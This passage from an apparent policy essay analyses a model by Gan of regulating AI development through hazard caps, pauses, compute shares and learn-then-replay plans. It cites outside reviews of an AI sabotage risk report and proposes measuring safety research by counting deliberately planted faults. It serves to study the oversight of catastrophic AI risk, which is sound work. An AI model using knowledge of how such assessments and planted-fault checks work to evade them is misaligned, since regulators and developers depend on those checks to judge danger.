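| 10% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.21 |

At 5 percent, the hazard at full speed peaks at about 0.044 a month, just under the cap. Someone who believes the 5 percent figure and accepts Gan's estimate of productivity would expect the cap never to slow anyone down, while someone who believes the 75 percent figure would expect it to use the whole year of delay. A cap could therefore win support from people who would never agree on the length of a pause, because each expects it to do what they already think is right. The cap also commits the regulator to planning for the worst combination, high risk and unproductive research.

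### Learning first and developing later

The last column of the table describes a plan that Gan calls "learn-then-replay". For 12 months, companies stop making AI more capable and put all their compute into safety research. They then follow their original development path, a year late. Because compute keeps growing, this development takes only an eighth of their compute, and the rest goes to safety research.

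In the main scenario, the plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At that level, the year of learning makes later models about 7 times safer and research during development makes them another 16 times safer, for a total of about 115. The total has to be twice 57 because training a stronger model adds as much danger as having one. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor proved that none exists.

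At a research productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75 percent chance at full speed, but that figure assumes a productivity of 1, at which the plan would leave only a 2 percent chance. Lower productivity would also make full speed more dangerous, raising the risk to 94 percent at a productivity of 0.5. The plan therefore reduces the risk by more than Gan's comparison suggests.

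The plan is severe, though, because customers get no service until the climb ends in month 30. They lose all the value of AI services over the first two years, but only 13 percent over five years, because the companies resume full service in the second half, when most of the value comes. A company with no customers for two and a half years would also struggle to keep buying chips, yet the plan depends on compute doubling every six months. Gan assumes this doubling continues under any rule.

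Better evidence would reduce the loss from the plan. If a regulator could rule out any productivity below 1, companies could learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of their compute to development, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The loss over five years would fall to 4.1 percent, although customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. Gan chooses this plan to meet the cap exactly, so it leaves an 8 percent risk if productivity is exactly 1.

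The plan also depends on early safety research still working on later models. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete during the climb to those models, the plan to learn first requires a productivity of 1.07, which is more than Gan assumes. This is a serious concern for anyone who shares Amodei's doubts about what researchers could learn from the models of 2023.

The cap alone would also allow a high total risk. Staying at the cap of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. The plan's actual risk is far lower because its hazard stays well under the cap most of the time. Gan suggests that a budget for the total hazard would limit the overall probability directly. To keep that probability to 8 percent, the budget for the whole climb would be about 0.083, which would be used up in less than two months at the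 cap.

### When to take the year

A regulator that can impose a year of delay also has to choose when to start it. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the compute normally used for capability research goes to safety research instead. After the pause, companies resume developing AI at the original pace.

| How safety research works | Best month to start | Risk left if the pause starts at once | Risk left at the best start |
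|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout, and all of it stays useful | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive by the end | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early knowledge becomes obsolete | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive by the end, and half becomes obsolete | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Someone unsure which row is right can start at once and lose at most about three percentage points, or about six with a 36-month climb. Starting too late is a worse mistake. In the first row, a short pause of this kind lowers the risk only if it begins before month 16.7. After that, the current model is so dangerous that spending extra time with it adds more risk than the research removes. This seems a better reason to pause early than the claim that early research is always the most useful, because it holds even if that claim is false.

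The choice of cap can determine whether this kind of pause works. With the last row's assumptions and a looser cap of 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Research from an earlier pause would fade too much to protect the final models, and the companies would break the cap before a later one began. Under the main cap, no start date works, and even a pause that began immediately would need to last 35.5 months.

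Gan also shows that, if a regulator cares only about the probability of catastrophe, the best choice at any start date is either not to pause or to use all the available delay. Bostrom often finds that a pause between these extremes is best because he counts deaths during the pause. Gan doesn't count them, so his results can show which pause is safest but not which is best overall.

### Rules that fix compute

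A cap on danger keeps the risk steady and lets the delay vary. Rules about compute fix the delay instead, so the risk varies. For example, if a company may use only 7.7 percent of its compute for capability research, its models arrive on the same dates however well safety research goes. Gan compares this to the choice in economics between controlling prices and controlling quantities.

He compares the AI Futures Project's options, and some variants, in ten versions of how safety research might work. Each rule delays AI by up to a year, except the one that moves compute from customers to safety, which causes no delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off a 75 percent risk in four of the ten versions. A minus sign means the risk goes up.

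| Rule | Main scenario | Research a quarter as productive | Half of knowledge becomes obsolete | Research speeds up as compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 47.2 | 70.9 |
| Pause, freed compute goes to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 67.8 |
| More safety research at customers' expense | 29.1 | 7.4 | 21.3 | 43.7 |
| Pause, all compute goes to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 16.6 |
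| Monthly cap on danger | 10.5 | −24.5 | −1.9 | 73.7 |
| Only older models may do AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | −0.1 | 36.0 |

The cap does badly in most of these columns because Gan's companies go at full speed for about 13 months and then slow down just enough to stay under the limit. They spend the extra year with the most dangerous models. If they learned first under the same cap, the risk in the main scenario would be 2 percent instead of 64.5 percent. A regulator that imposes a cap therefore also needs to control how companies meet it.

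The cap may not keep to the deadline either. If research is half as productive as expected, the cap delays AI by 25 months. Whether it then raises or lowers the estimated risk depends on how dangerous people think full speed is. If they still put the risk at full speed at 75 percent, the cap raises it to 82 percent. If they put it at 94 percent because they think weaker research makes full speed more dangerous, the cap lowers it to 88 percent. The same problem came up when building a credal set, where it mattered which beliefs about risk were paired with which beliefs about safety progress.

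The first four rules in the table lower the risk in all ten versions, so each is better than full speed on every view in Gan's credal set, but none is best on every view. The minimum shares are best in the main scenario, and the pause with safety research is best if research is a quarter as productive. Because Gan's pause starts early, in month 1.5, it also lowers the risk by 4.9 points even if safety research achieves nothing, whereas the minimum shares raise the risk in that case.

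Gan also tries a fixed split, with 8 percent of compute for capability research, 50 percent for safety and 42 percent for customers. In all ten versions it lowers the risk and delays AI by no more than 11.5 months. It reduces services by at most 5.2 percent over five years, but by up to 45 percent over two. A regulator could enforce the split without estimating the danger, and could promise a date. But it couldn't guarantee a level of safety, because the hazard reaches 0.42 a month in some versions, more than eight times the cap.

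### What someone would have to measure

These rules need different kinds of evidence. A rule that sets shares of compute requires inspectors who can tell safety research from capability research, which is difficult, but they would be judging activity in a data centre. A cap requires someone to estimate the chance of catastrophe each month. To promise that companies can meet both the cap and the deadline, the regulator would also have to know how much a month of research reduces the danger and how much of that protection carries over to stronger models.

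Assessors have to base the monthly estimate of risk on indirect evidence, such as tests, near misses and arguments about what a system can do, because a record without catastrophes isn't enough. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent a month with 95 percent confidence from the record alone would take about 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe or any change in the AI.

Some public evidence of how well outside reviewers can check a company's risk reports comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews Anthropic's reports on its own. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers saw an unredacted version of the report and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of another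 Anthropic report, on the risk of a model automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. Outside reviewers can evidently get access to confidential material and influence what a company publishes.

Reviews of this kind judge whether a company has presented its evidence clearly and analysed it well. A cap would demand much more of assessors, who would have to tell a hazard of 1.6 percent a month from, say, 5 percent. They would have to do it quickly, because three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months. If the evidence is incomplete and they have to rely on judgment, the optimist and the pessimist will disagree about whether a company has broken the cap, just as they now disagree about whether to pause.

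A company could start measuring the productivity of safety research by counting how many deliberately planted faults its methods catch, which is easier than measuring their effect on catastrophe. It could set aside the safety methods it has in January and apply them unchanged to the model it trains in July. Comparing their July count with January's would show how much of the old protection had carried over, and comparing it with the count for July's newer methods would show what six months of research had added. The results would cover only faults that people know how to plant, but they could show whether half of the old protection had been lost in six months. In Gan's scenario, a loss of half over the whole climb is enough for a policy of learning first to fail at the productivity he assumes.
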